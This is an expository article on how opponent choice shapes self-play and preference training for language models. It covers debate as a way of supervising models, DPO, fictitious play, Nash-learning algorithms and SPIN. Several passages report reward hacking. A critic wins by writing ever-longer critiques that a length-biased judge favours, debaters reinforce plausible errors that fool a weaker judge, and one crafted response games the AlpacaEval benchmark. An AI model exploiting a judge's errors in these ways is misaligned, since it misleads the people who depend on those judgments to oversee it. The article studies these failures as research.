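# How the choice of opponent shapes self-play training and preference data for language models

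## Opponents, judges and preference pairs

Self-play is a machine learning method in which a system improves by competing against itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it by an agent's interactions with copies or past versions of itself. Its best-known products are programs that play Go, chess and poker better than people do. In self-play with a language model, two instances of the model each write a text, a judge (a person or another model) picks the better one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make that kind of text more likely. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and a copy of its weights saved at one point in training is called a *checkpoint*.

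A model in self-play training can compete against its current version, a version from a few hundred updates ago, or the version from before training began. Preference training, where a model learns from pairs of texts with one marked better than the other, involves a similar choice of which texts to pair and how much they should differ. In self-play training, these two choices are partly the same.

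### The debate proposal

*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei at OpenAI, proposes supervising a system whose answers are too hard for a person to check by having two agents debate in front of a human judge. Both agents receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge reads the whole exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each agent gains exactly what the other loses.

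Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob counters that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge had not thought of passports. The exchange brought up the fact that decided the answer without listing every other argument for either place.

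The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, they hope that both agents tell the truth at any Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. In their analogy from complexity theory, a judge who can only check answers directly can supervise problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With optimal play, a debate before the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably far larger. But the theorem does not show how to train agents to play optimally.

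Irving and colleagues' answer to that was self-play, and one reason for their optimism was a "natural curriculum". If both agents start out random, Alice need only beat a random player. As she gets stronger, Bob has to improve, which makes her task harder in turn. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, had made the same argument for simulated wrestlers and goalkeepers, saying that an agent at any level faces a suitably difficult task if its opponents are at about the same level. Yet in their own experiments, training against the most recent opponent let one agent get ahead early, and the other never caught up. Irving and colleagues had a related worry, that agents might learn honesty, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to the first dishonest player they met.

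The evidence in 2018 was thin. Irving and colleagues ran one experiment, in which the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% with random pixels and 88.9% when an honest and a lying player took turns revealing them. Both players chose their moves by tree search, without a trained network, so the result supports the claim that honesty has an advantage in this game but doesn't show whether self-play training would find honest strategies. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement accompanying the paper, acknowledged that self-play had no theoretical guarantees.

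Whether a debate helps the judge depends on who is judging, even when no training is involved. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate scientific topics. Reading a debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

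### From verdict to reward

Training requires the judge's verdict as a number, and *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes nearly the simplest way to get one. Each question is about a story that the debaters can read but the judge can't, and has two candidate answers. The training program prompts one model twice, once to argue for answer A and once for answer B. A judge model receives the question, the answers and both arguments, and outputs a logit (a raw score, before conversion to a probability) for each answer. The reward for the A argument is the logit of A minus the logit of B, and the reward for the B argument is the negative of that number. The program then uses both arguments to update the model's single set of weights.

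In a critique game, a *generator* produces an answer and a *critic* assesses or attacks it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built at Google DeepMind. The generator gets a mathematics problem, reasons in private, and writes a visible solution. The critic sees the problem and that solution, and writes a critique with a limit of 50 to 150 words, depending on the run. A weaker model, frozen throughout training, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the generator's final answer is correct. The generator's reward is $r$, the fraction of votes in its favour, and the critic's is $1-r$, so if six votes go to the generator, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One policy plays both roles under different prompts, and roughly half of each training batch comes from each role.

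Sharing weights does not make the two roles equally easy to win. In preliminary runs without the word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model gains reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing better work. Kenton and colleagues track it by comparing the judge's verdicts with the answer key, which is not used in the reward. When the correlation between the two falls during training, the policy is learning to exploit the judge's errors. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which the debaters have become so much more capable than the judge that training reinforces sophisticated errors that look plausible to it.

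Researchers measure what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues to the judge unopposed. The baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) has a single expert argue for the correct answer with 50% probability, so the judge can't just trust it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) let the judge question the consultant and still found a large gap: model judges reached 76% accuracy with debate and 54% with consultancy. Selecting for more persuasive arguments widened the gap, because it made judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. Training studies use the term more loosely. In *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, the consultant is a lone proposer that picks its own answer, which is close to ordinary reinforcement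 learning with a model as grader.

To help the judge, an opponent also has to know something the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts on code and logic problems for three of five model pairings and made no difference for the other two. The critic helped only in pairings where it was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

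### Four kinds of opponent

In all of the self-play games above, the policy can play against different versions of itself. A *live copy* always has the policy's current weights, as in the Anthropic and DeepMind runs. A *snapshot opponent* is a frozen checkpoint that plays until a newer one replaces it, and the number of updates between replacements is the *refresh interval*. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a two-sided form of this freezing as normal practice, in which one agent stays fixed while the other adapts to it, and then they swap.

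An *opponent pool* keeps many past checkpoints and draws one for each game or batch. It is usually meant to stop the policy from forgetting how to beat old strategies or cycling through the same ones. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added its current policy to a pool every 500 iterations and drew a new opponent each iteration, according to *Improving Fictitious Play Reinforcement Learning with Expanding Models* (2019). *Syllabus* (2024) trained for 4,000 updates in a small laser-tag game and added a checkpoint every 800. A designer can draw evenly from the pool, favour recent checkpoints or favour those that still win. A *fixed opponent* never changes during training. It may be the policy's own starting checkpoint or an unrelated model.

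One way to compare the four opponents is by lag, the number of updates by which the opponent trails the policy. In a run of 1,000 updates numbered 0 to 999, a live copy always has a lag of 0. A snapshot refreshed every 200 updates has a lag that rises from 0 to 199 between refreshes, so its average lag is (0 + 1 + … + 199)/200 = 99.5. The starting model, kept to the end, has a lag equal to the update number, which averages 499.5. A pool's average lag depends on how opponents are drawn from it. If the pool gains a checkpoint every 200 updates, beginning with update 0, and each checkpoint in it is equally likely to be drawn, the average lag is 299.5.

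| Opponent | Lag at update 0 | Lag at update 999 | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live copy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Snapshot, refreshed every 200 updates | 0 | 199 | 99.5 |
| Pool, even draw, new entry every 200 updates | 0 | 599 (mean of five checkpoints) | 299.5 |
| Starting model, never replaced | 0 | 999 | 499.5 |

With a refresh interval of $k$ updates that divides the run evenly, the average lag is $(k-1)/2$. An interval of 1 gives the live copy and an interval of 1,000 gives the starting model, so the live copy, the periodically refreshed copy and the starting model differ only in refresh interval. A pool is different because the policy faces several opponents over the same stretch of training. Lag counts updates and doesn't measure skill, so 200 updates early in a run may change a model far more than 200 at the end. Lag has no meaning for an unrelated fixed opponent.

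The win rate against a live copy is also useless for measuring progress, because if both sides have the same job, it should stay near one half however good the model gets. Researchers therefore use *cross-play*, matches between different checkpoints or different models. Khan and colleagues play each match twice with the assigned answers swapped, since some answers are easier to defend, and fit Elo ratings (the skill scores used in competitive chess) to the results. They measure judge accuracy separately, in matches between equal copies.

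### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A *completion* is one text that a model produces for a prompt. A *preference pair* is two completions to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. To turn such labels into something a model can learn from, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard account of how comparisons arise from hidden scores:

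$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the completions, $r(x,y)$ is the hidden quality score, or reward, of a completion, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each completion has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring completion a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Elo ratings use the same curve on a different scale.

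The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Developers fit a reward model to the labels, then train the policy to earn a high score from it:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

In this expression, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, assigns to completion $y$. The *reference model* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen model, normally the policy's starting point. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and over completions sampled from the policy. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalized.

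Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. The best policy for the objective above has a known formula, $\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from the policy's own probabilities. Let $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the number of times likelier the policy is than the reference model to write $y$. Then:

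$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over $\mathcal{D}$, the dataset of pairs, $y_w$ the chosen completion (the winner), $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser), and $\log$ the natural logarithm. At the first update the policy equals the reference model, both ratios are 1, and every pair has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, whether its completions are nearly identical or worlds apart. Suppose the policy then becomes twice as likely to write the chosen text and half as likely to write the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$ the loss for that pair falls to about 0.626. (How the gradient weights different pairs matters for the experiments on paired completions.)

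In reinforcement learning on a scalar reward, the policy writes completions, the judge scores each one, and the update favours those that scored well, by an amount that depends on the score. The data are *on-policy*, meaning they come from the model being trained, at or near its current weights. Standard DPO instead uses a dataset fixed in advance. Rafailov and colleagues sample the pairs from the reference model where they can, so the data match the policy at first but become less representative of its outputs as training changes it, unless developers stop to sample new pairs. DPO's labels also record which completion won but not by how much, so the loss treats a narrow win the same as a decisive one.

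### How the opponent shapes the pairs

Self-play can supply the pairs. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, have two copies of a model debate a reading question over two turns, with each debater answering the other's opening in the second. A preference pair consists of two speeches for the *same* side of the same question. The score of a speech is the confidence that the judge has in that side at the end of the debate, and the higher-scoring speech becomes the preferred one. (They alter the DPO loss so that the size of the gap counts too.)

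The opponent affects this procedure in two ways. Its opening speech is part of the prompt for the second turn, so it affects which completions the policy samples. Its replies affect the judge's final confidence, and so which completion wins. Suppose one speech relies on a striking but badly misread quotation, and a second on a dull but accurate one. If the opponent is an early checkpoint that doesn't challenge the misreading, the judge ends with a confidence of 0.8 after the first speech and 0.7 after the second. If a later checkpoint points out the misreading, the figures become 0.4 and 0.65, which reverses the preference label for the same two speeches.

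The curriculum argument also applies to preference data, because an opponent that is too weak or too strong can make the labels less informative. If the opponent is so weak that the judge sides with the policy whatever it writes, both of the policy's speeches score close to 1 and the label mostly reflects the judge's noise. The same happens when the opponent always wins, except that both speeches score close to 0.

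The *within-pair difference* is how much the two completions in a pair differ, in quality or in content. It is easily confused with *dataset breadth*, which is how varied the completions are across the whole dataset. A dataset of ten thousand pairs is narrow if every chosen text is a polished five-paragraph essay and every rejected text is the same kind of gibberish, even though the difference within each pair is enormous. A dataset of poems, computer programs and legal letters is broad, but its within-pair differences are tiny if each rejected text differs from the chosen one by a single wrong word. A pair can also differ greatly in content but not in quality, as when two equally good answers share hardly a sentence.

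## What game theory predicts for current, past and fixed opponents

A *best response* is a strategy that scores highest on average against a given opponent. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game with one equilibrium, in which both players choose each move a third of the time. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, every move scores 0 on average against this mix, so the mix is a best response to itself.

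Suppose a policy trains against a fixed opponent that plays rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, paper averages 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per game, rock averages 0, and scissors averages −0.1. The best response to this slight bias is to play paper every time. That strategy is as exploitable as possible, because an opponent that always plays scissors beats it every game.

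*Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that a designer can treat a fixed opponent as part of the environment, which turns the game into ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning. The policy then loses no reward for weaknesses that this opponent never exploits.

Researchers estimate a policy's *exploitability* by freezing it and training a new opponent to beat it. McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026), in *FootsiesGym*, did this for several policies in a simple fighting game. One method, EMAgnet, penalizes the policy for drifting away from a moving average of its own weights. Its policies beat two versions of plain self-play head to head, yet the specially trained opponents earned the most against them. So a policy can beat its rivals and still be the easiest to exploit. (These estimates are lower bounds, because a better-trained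 opponent might win more.)

### Cycling and fictitious play

Suppose a policy playing rock-paper-scissors repeatedly learns a best response to its latest snapshot, and each response becomes the next snapshot. A policy that starts with rock moves to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but after 3,000 replacements the policy is no better than it was at the start. When strategies beat each other in a circle like this, a high win rate against the previous checkpoint is not evidence of progress.

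A live copy changes with every update, so the policy never gets as far as a full best response. Small steps don't prevent the cycling, though. Consider a standard update that multiplies the probability $\pi(m)$ of each move $m$ by $e^{\eta a(m)}$, where $a(m)$ is the move's average payoff against the live copy and $\eta$ is a small step size. It then divides by a constant $Z$ so that the probabilities sum to one. If $u$ is the even mix, one update changes the policy's distance from equilibrium, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[u\,\|\,\pi]$, by

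$$\log Z - \frac{\eta}{3}\sum_m a(m) = \log Z, \qquad Z = \sum_m \pi(m)\,e^{\eta a(m)} \ge 1.$$

The sum disappears because the three payoffs in rock-paper-scissors add up to zero. $Z$ is at least 1 because the policy earns 0 on average against its own copy and the exponential function curves upwards. For a policy that uses all three moves, $Z$ equals 1 only at the even mix. From any other mix of the three, every update moves the policy farther from equilibrium, and it spirals outwards.

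In *fictitious play*, which George Brown published in 1951, each new move is a best response to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the average play of both sides converges to equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player might start with rock and then always play the best response to its own past moves, repeating its last move when best responses tie. It plays 1 rock, 3 papers, 6 scissors, 9 rocks and 12 papers, and each later run is three moves longer than the one before. After 31 games the shares are 32% rock, 48% paper and 19% scissors. After 9,964 games they are 34.2%, 32.5% and 33.3%, close to the even mix, but the last 243 moves are all rock. An opponent who met only the latest version of this player would have won 243 games in a row by playing paper.

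### The average and the final model

Developers normally deploy one final model, which Robinson's theorem does not cover. To deploy the average instead, they would have to store every checkpoint and pick one at random for each conversation. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, consider this too demanding in storage and computation, so they require *last-iterate convergence*, meaning that the final policy itself ends up close to equilibrium.

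Averaging the weights takes less compute. A network with averaged weights doesn't have to behave like the average of the networks, so the theorem doesn't cover this either, but it has worked in at least one large game. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for a real-time strategy game and kept a moving average of its weights over roughly the last thousand iterations. From iteration 4,000 on, the averaged model beat the latest one at every checkpoint they tested, by an average of 65 Elo points, or about 59% of games won. By iteration 39,000, the lead had shrunk to 32 points, or about 55% of games won.

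That policy trained only against a live copy of itself, yet it won 189 of 256 games against the player the game's community considers its best ever. The outward spiral above is therefore possible but not certain. Straka and colleagues also rewarded randomness in the policy's choices to stop it from settling on a narrow strategy too early. The plain update in the derivation doesn't include that reward.

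Opponent pools are loosely based on fictitious play. A pool that keeps every checkpoint and samples them evenly comes closest, because the policy then trains against roughly the average of its past selves. Rho and colleagues give the newest checkpoint 60% to 80% of the games and spread the rest evenly over older ones. They want opponents strong enough to be worth playing and varied enough that the policy doesn't specialize against one of them.

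*Prioritized fictitious self-play* chooses among the old checkpoints by difficulty. DeepMind's AlphaStar program used the rule for StarCraft II, and McDonald and colleagues adapted it to a pool of up to 16 past checkpoints of a single policy. In their version, 80% of games are against the current policy. The remaining 20% go to past checkpoints, with weights

$$w_i \propto \sqrt{1-\hat p_i},$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the policy's estimated win rate against checkpoint $i$. Suppose the pool holds three checkpoints and the policy's win rates against them are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The square roots are 0.316, 0.632 and 0.837, which add up to 1.785, so the checkpoints receive about 3.5%, 7.1% and 9.4% of all games. An even draw would give each of them 6.7%.

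A checkpoint that the policy always beats gets zero weight and drops out of training. McDonald and colleagues keep updating the win rates with separate evaluation games, so the checkpoint returns if the policy starts losing to it. This is a sensible way to use a limited number of games, but Robinson's theorem doesn't apply because the opponent is no longer the plain average of past play.

### When a judge's preferences are cyclic

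Completions can also beat each other in a circle. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) gives the simplest case, in which a judge always prefers $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$, and $c$ to $a$. A single reward score for each completion can't represent these preferences, because $a$ would have to score higher than itself.

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) show how a divided population can produce a milder cycle. Suppose there are three completions, A, B and C, and three equally large groups of people. The first group always prefers A to B, the second B to C, and the third C to A. Each group splits evenly on the other two comparisons. A randomly chosen person then prefers A to B with probability (1 + ½ + ½)/3 = 2/3, and the same goes for B over C and C over A.

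Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference of 2/3 means a score gap of $\log 2$. The three gaps around the cycle would have to add up to $3\log 2$, but the gaps between three fixed scores always add up to zero. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit gives all three completions the same score, so the model predicts 50% where the actual preference is 67%.

If the groups are slightly unequal, say 30%, 35% and 35%, a reward model gives B the highest score. A policy that maximizes this reward and nothing else will write B every time, although 65% of people prefer A to B. The alternative that Munos and colleagues propose is a *Nash policy*:

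$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that the judge prefers a completion from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. Either policy could copy the other, so no policy can guarantee a win rate above one half. A Nash policy guarantees a win rate of at least one half against every opponent. In the example, it writes A 35% of the time, B 35% and C 30%. A small change in group sizes changes these percentages only slightly, but it can make the reward-maximizing policy switch from one completion to another.

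How much this matters in practice depends on how often real judges have cyclic preferences. Munos and colleagues note that researchers have long disputed whether individuals have them, but that a population can have them even when none of its members do. If a judge's preferences fit a reward score and one completion scores highest, always writing that completion is also a Nash policy.

### Algorithms that seek a Nash policy

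Most of these algorithms train a single policy against some version of itself. They differ in which version they use and in whether their proofs cover the final policy or only an average.

Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues, uses an opponent partway between the policy and its starting model. The opponent's probability for a completion is proportional to $\pi(y\mid x)^{1-\beta}\,\mu(y\mid x)^{\beta}$, where $\mu$ is the starting model and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. (This $\beta$ is a mixing weight, unlike the one in the DPO loss.) If the policy gives two completions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the starting model gives them 50% each, then with $\beta = 0.5$ the opponent gives them 75% and 25%. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes a range from pure self-play at $\beta = 0$ to a fixed data-generating policy at $\beta = 1$.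 A designer can therefore choose an opponent between the current policy and a fixed one without storing any old checkpoints except the starting model.

Munos and colleagues prove that the final policy of Nash-MD converges to the equilibrium of a *regularized* game, in which each player is also penalized for diverging from the reference model. This penalty pulls the equilibrium towards the reference model and away from what the judge prefers. The proof applies to a *tabular* policy, which stores a separate probability for every completion, and not to a neural network. Their second algorithm, Nash-EMA, is closer to fictitious play because its opponent's weights are a moving average of the policy's past weights.

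*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) introduces Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), which uses the current policy as its own opponent. The policy writes several completions, and each one's reward is the share of the others that it beats. A completion that beats three of four others gets 0.75. The guarantee applies to the average of the policies over the training run. The experiments were on simulated control tasks, not language.

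The exact version of *Direct Nash Optimization* works in rounds, with the policy from the start of the round as its snapshot opponent. Each completion's reward $r$ is its win rate against that snapshot, and the update multiplies the completion's probability by $e^{r/\eta}$. With $\eta = 0.1$, a completion with a win rate of 0.7 gains a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$ over one with a win rate of 0.5. Apart from notation this is the same update that spiralled outwards in rock-paper-scissors, and again it is the average of all the rounds that converges to equilibrium. Each new policy also provably beats the one before it. But paper, scissors and rock each beat their predecessor too, so that property alone doesn't rule out cycling. (Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, also uses a snapshot opponent but aims to match the distribution of its training texts, not to find a Nash policy.)

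Language-model versions of the algorithm omit most of what the proof requires. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the practical variant and ran it in 2024 on two small models. For each prompt, the policy wrote five completions, and GPT-4o scored these and one of its own from 0 to 6. The policy then trained with the DPO loss on pairs whose scores were far enough apart. After three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o had risen from 31.7% to 45.3%.

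Tsai and colleagues say this procedure doesn't inherit the guarantees, because it uses finite samples, rating scores in place of win rates, a filter on the pairs, and a single final checkpoint. Their result also comes from one training run in which GPT-4o was the teacher, the judge and the opponent. It shows that GPT-4o rated the model higher after training, but not whether the final policy is near an equilibrium. Testing that would require training an opponent against it.

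Several newer algorithms come with proofs about the final policy. Chen, Zhou and colleagues compare them by *duality gap*, which measures how badly the best possible opponent could beat a policy. A gap of 0.02 means that no opponent wins more than 51% of comparisons. The number of steps needed to reach a gap of $\delta$ grows as $1/\delta^2$ for Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) and as $1/\delta$ for Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO). For Chen, Zhou and colleagues' own candidate, Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Update (OMWU), it grows only as $\log(1/\delta)$. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.02 would take MPO 2,500 steps, EGPO 50 and OMWU about 4.

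OMWU is fast because it looks ahead. The policy first takes a provisional step, assuming its opponent will play as it did last time. It then goes back and takes the real step against the provisional policy. The opponent is in effect a forecast of where the policy is heading, which damps the spiral that a plain live copy produces. When Chen, Zhou and colleagues ran OMWU on a three-way cycle, starting near "always choose the first answer", the policy oscillated for a while and then approached the equilibrium.

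The fast rate only begins after that initial phase, which can be long. It also requires an equilibrium that gives every possible action a positive probability. That assumption is natural for rock-paper-scissors but hard to accept for language. Most possible strings are gibberish, and a string of gibberish that loses to every other completion has zero probability in any equilibrium.

| Algorithm | Opponent | What provably converges |
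|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Mixture of live copy and starting model | Final policy, in the regularized game |
| SPO | Live copy | Average of the policies |
| Direct Nash Optimization, exact version | Snapshot, refreshed every round | Average of the policies |
| EGPO | Look-ahead version of the policy | Final policy |
| OMWU | Look-ahead version of the policy | Final policy, if an equilibrium uses every action |

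None of these opponents will expose a weakness in an area that neither side ever writes about. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that standard iterative Nash learning can explore too little. In bad cases, its losses during learning grow exponentially as the penalty for leaving the reference model gets weaker. If the losses scaled by a factor of exactly $e^{1/\beta}$, with $\beta$ now the strength of that penalty, lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise the factor from about 148 to about 22,000. The paper removes the exponential factor by adding a policy for exploration and a term that resembles supervised fine-tuning.

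### Noisy best responses

Fictitious play is also predictable, so an opponent who knows the history can work out the player's next move and prepare for it. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when the player adds randomness before choosing a best response.

Chen and colleagues measure success by *regret*, the extra reward a player would have earned by playing the single best move in every round. If both players in a zero-sum game have an average regret that shrinks towards zero, their average play approaches equilibrium. In language, where each move is a statement, statements 1,000 bits long give $N = 2^{1000}$ possible moves, too many for any algorithm to go through one by one. They therefore assume an *oracle* that returns the best response to a given history in a single step.

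Earlier work showed that even with an exact oracle, an efficient algorithm can still have regret on the order of $\sqrt{N}$, which is $2^{500}$ here. A *smooth* oracle adds a random number to every move's total score and returns the move with the highest sum. With a smooth oracle, regret over $T$ rounds is at most on the order of $\sqrt{T \ln N}$. Since $\ln N$ is about 693 in this example, the average regret per round falls to 0.1 after roughly 69,000 rounds, again ignoring constants.

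Chen and colleagues tested whether noise helps in debate by having GPT-3.5 argue both sides of 100 reading questions, with another copy as the judge. Only the debaters could see the passage. Each debate lasted up to five rounds, and after each round the judge gave a probability for each answer. In the control condition, every model always wrote its most likely text. They then tried adding random noise to the probabilities shown to the debaters, having the debaters sample their text more randomly, and doing both.

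All three changes raised the share of correct verdicts, but only the combination reached statistical significance (p = 0.045, one-tailed). This is weak evidence, because a standard correction for three comparisons would raise the p-value to about 0.135. The experiment also doesn't test the theorem directly, since it changed no model's weights and computed no best responses. It suggests that some randomness can help prompted debaters with a weak judge, but the case for smooth responses in training still rests on the mathematics.

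### Where large models break the assumptions

No training method finds an exact best response for a language model. A few gradient steps move the policy towards the sampled completions that did well, so a strong reply that it never samples has no effect. In the fighting game of McDonald and colleagues, for example, one special attack requires the player to hold a button for 15 consecutive steps and release it together with a direction, which random play does about 0.001% of the time. Landing the attack wins the round, yet almost none of the policies learned to use it. A language model's best reply in a debate may be equally hard to find by sampling.

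The theory also requires a consistent judge, meaning that if the judge prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability 0.7, it must prefer $y'$ to $y$ with probability 0.3. A judge that favours whichever completion comes first violates this. For example, it might pick the first of two identical texts 60% of the time, so the two probabilities add up to 1.2. Asking in both orders and averaging the results fixes this, but other biases can remain. A judge that reliably prefers longer texts is still consistent, and the Nash policy under that judge produces very long texts.

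Something like this may have happened in Tsai and colleagues' runs. The average completion from Mistral 7B grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters over three rounds, and the ratings had no explicit control for length. They also cite an attack on AlpacaEval 2.0, the benchmark they used, in which a model achieved a win rate of 86.5% by giving the same crafted response to every prompt. A stronger opponent doesn't help if the judge rewards the wrong thing, because the judge's preferences define the equilibrium.

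The classical results assume two players who can change their strategies separately. This assumption matters little when both sides have the same job, as in a comparison of two completions, because the game is symmetric and one policy can play both sides. Debaters with assigned answers have different jobs, as do a generator and a critic. In the DeepMind critique game, one set of weights plays both roles, so an update that improves the critic also changes the generator it is being trained against. Neither role can be trained toward a best response while the other stays fixed, and the proofs for fictitious play don't cover this case.

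## Fine-tuning against the previous checkpoint

Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, trains a language model against its own previous checkpoint and needs no judge. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, designed it for developers who have good example answers but nobody to compare completions. Developers usually use such examples for *supervised fine-tuning*, which raises the probability of each example answer. The starting model in the paper's experiments, a version of Mistral 7B, had already been fine-tuned this way, and another pass over the same examples lowered its average benchmark score from 58.14 to 57.23. SPIN makes better use of the examples by pairing each one with the model's own attempt.

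At the start of each round, the latest checkpoint writes a completion for each prompt in the dataset. The training program pairs each completion with the dataset's answer to the same prompt, labeling the dataset's answer chosen and the completion rejected. The policy trains on these pairs, and the resulting checkpoint becomes the opponent for the next round.

One prompt in the dataset asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The dataset's answer contains a disclaimer about missing current data and names buses as historically the most popular option. The starting model wrote that 55% drive, 23% use public transport, 12% cycle and 10% walk, figures it had probably made up. After one round of training, its answer had a similar disclaimer and no percentages.

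SPIN labels texts only by their source, so it treats the model's answer as rejected even when it is better than the dataset's. Chen and colleagues call the chosen answers human, but they took them from UltraChat200k, a collection of dialogues produced with OpenAI's Turbo models. Their experiments therefore show a small model learning to write more like a commercial one.

### From a guessing game to the DPO loss

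Chen and colleagues derive the training loss from a game with two players. The main player gives each text a score $f(x,y)$ and tries to score dataset answers above the opponent's completions. The opponent tries to write completions that score highly. If $y$ is the dataset's answer and $y'$ is a completion from the current opponent $\pi_t$, the main player minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big)\big], \qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z}).$$

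The logistic loss $\ell$ flattens as the gap between the scores grows. With a linear loss, the main player could keep lowering the loss by driving the scores towards infinity.

The opponent then looks for a new policy with a high average score, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from $\pi_t$. This is the RLHF objective with $f$ as the reward and $\pi_t$ as the reference model, so $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}$ can replace $f$, just as in the derivation of DPO. A single network can therefore play both parts, because training it to score texts well also produces the next opponent. The loss becomes

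$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPIN}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

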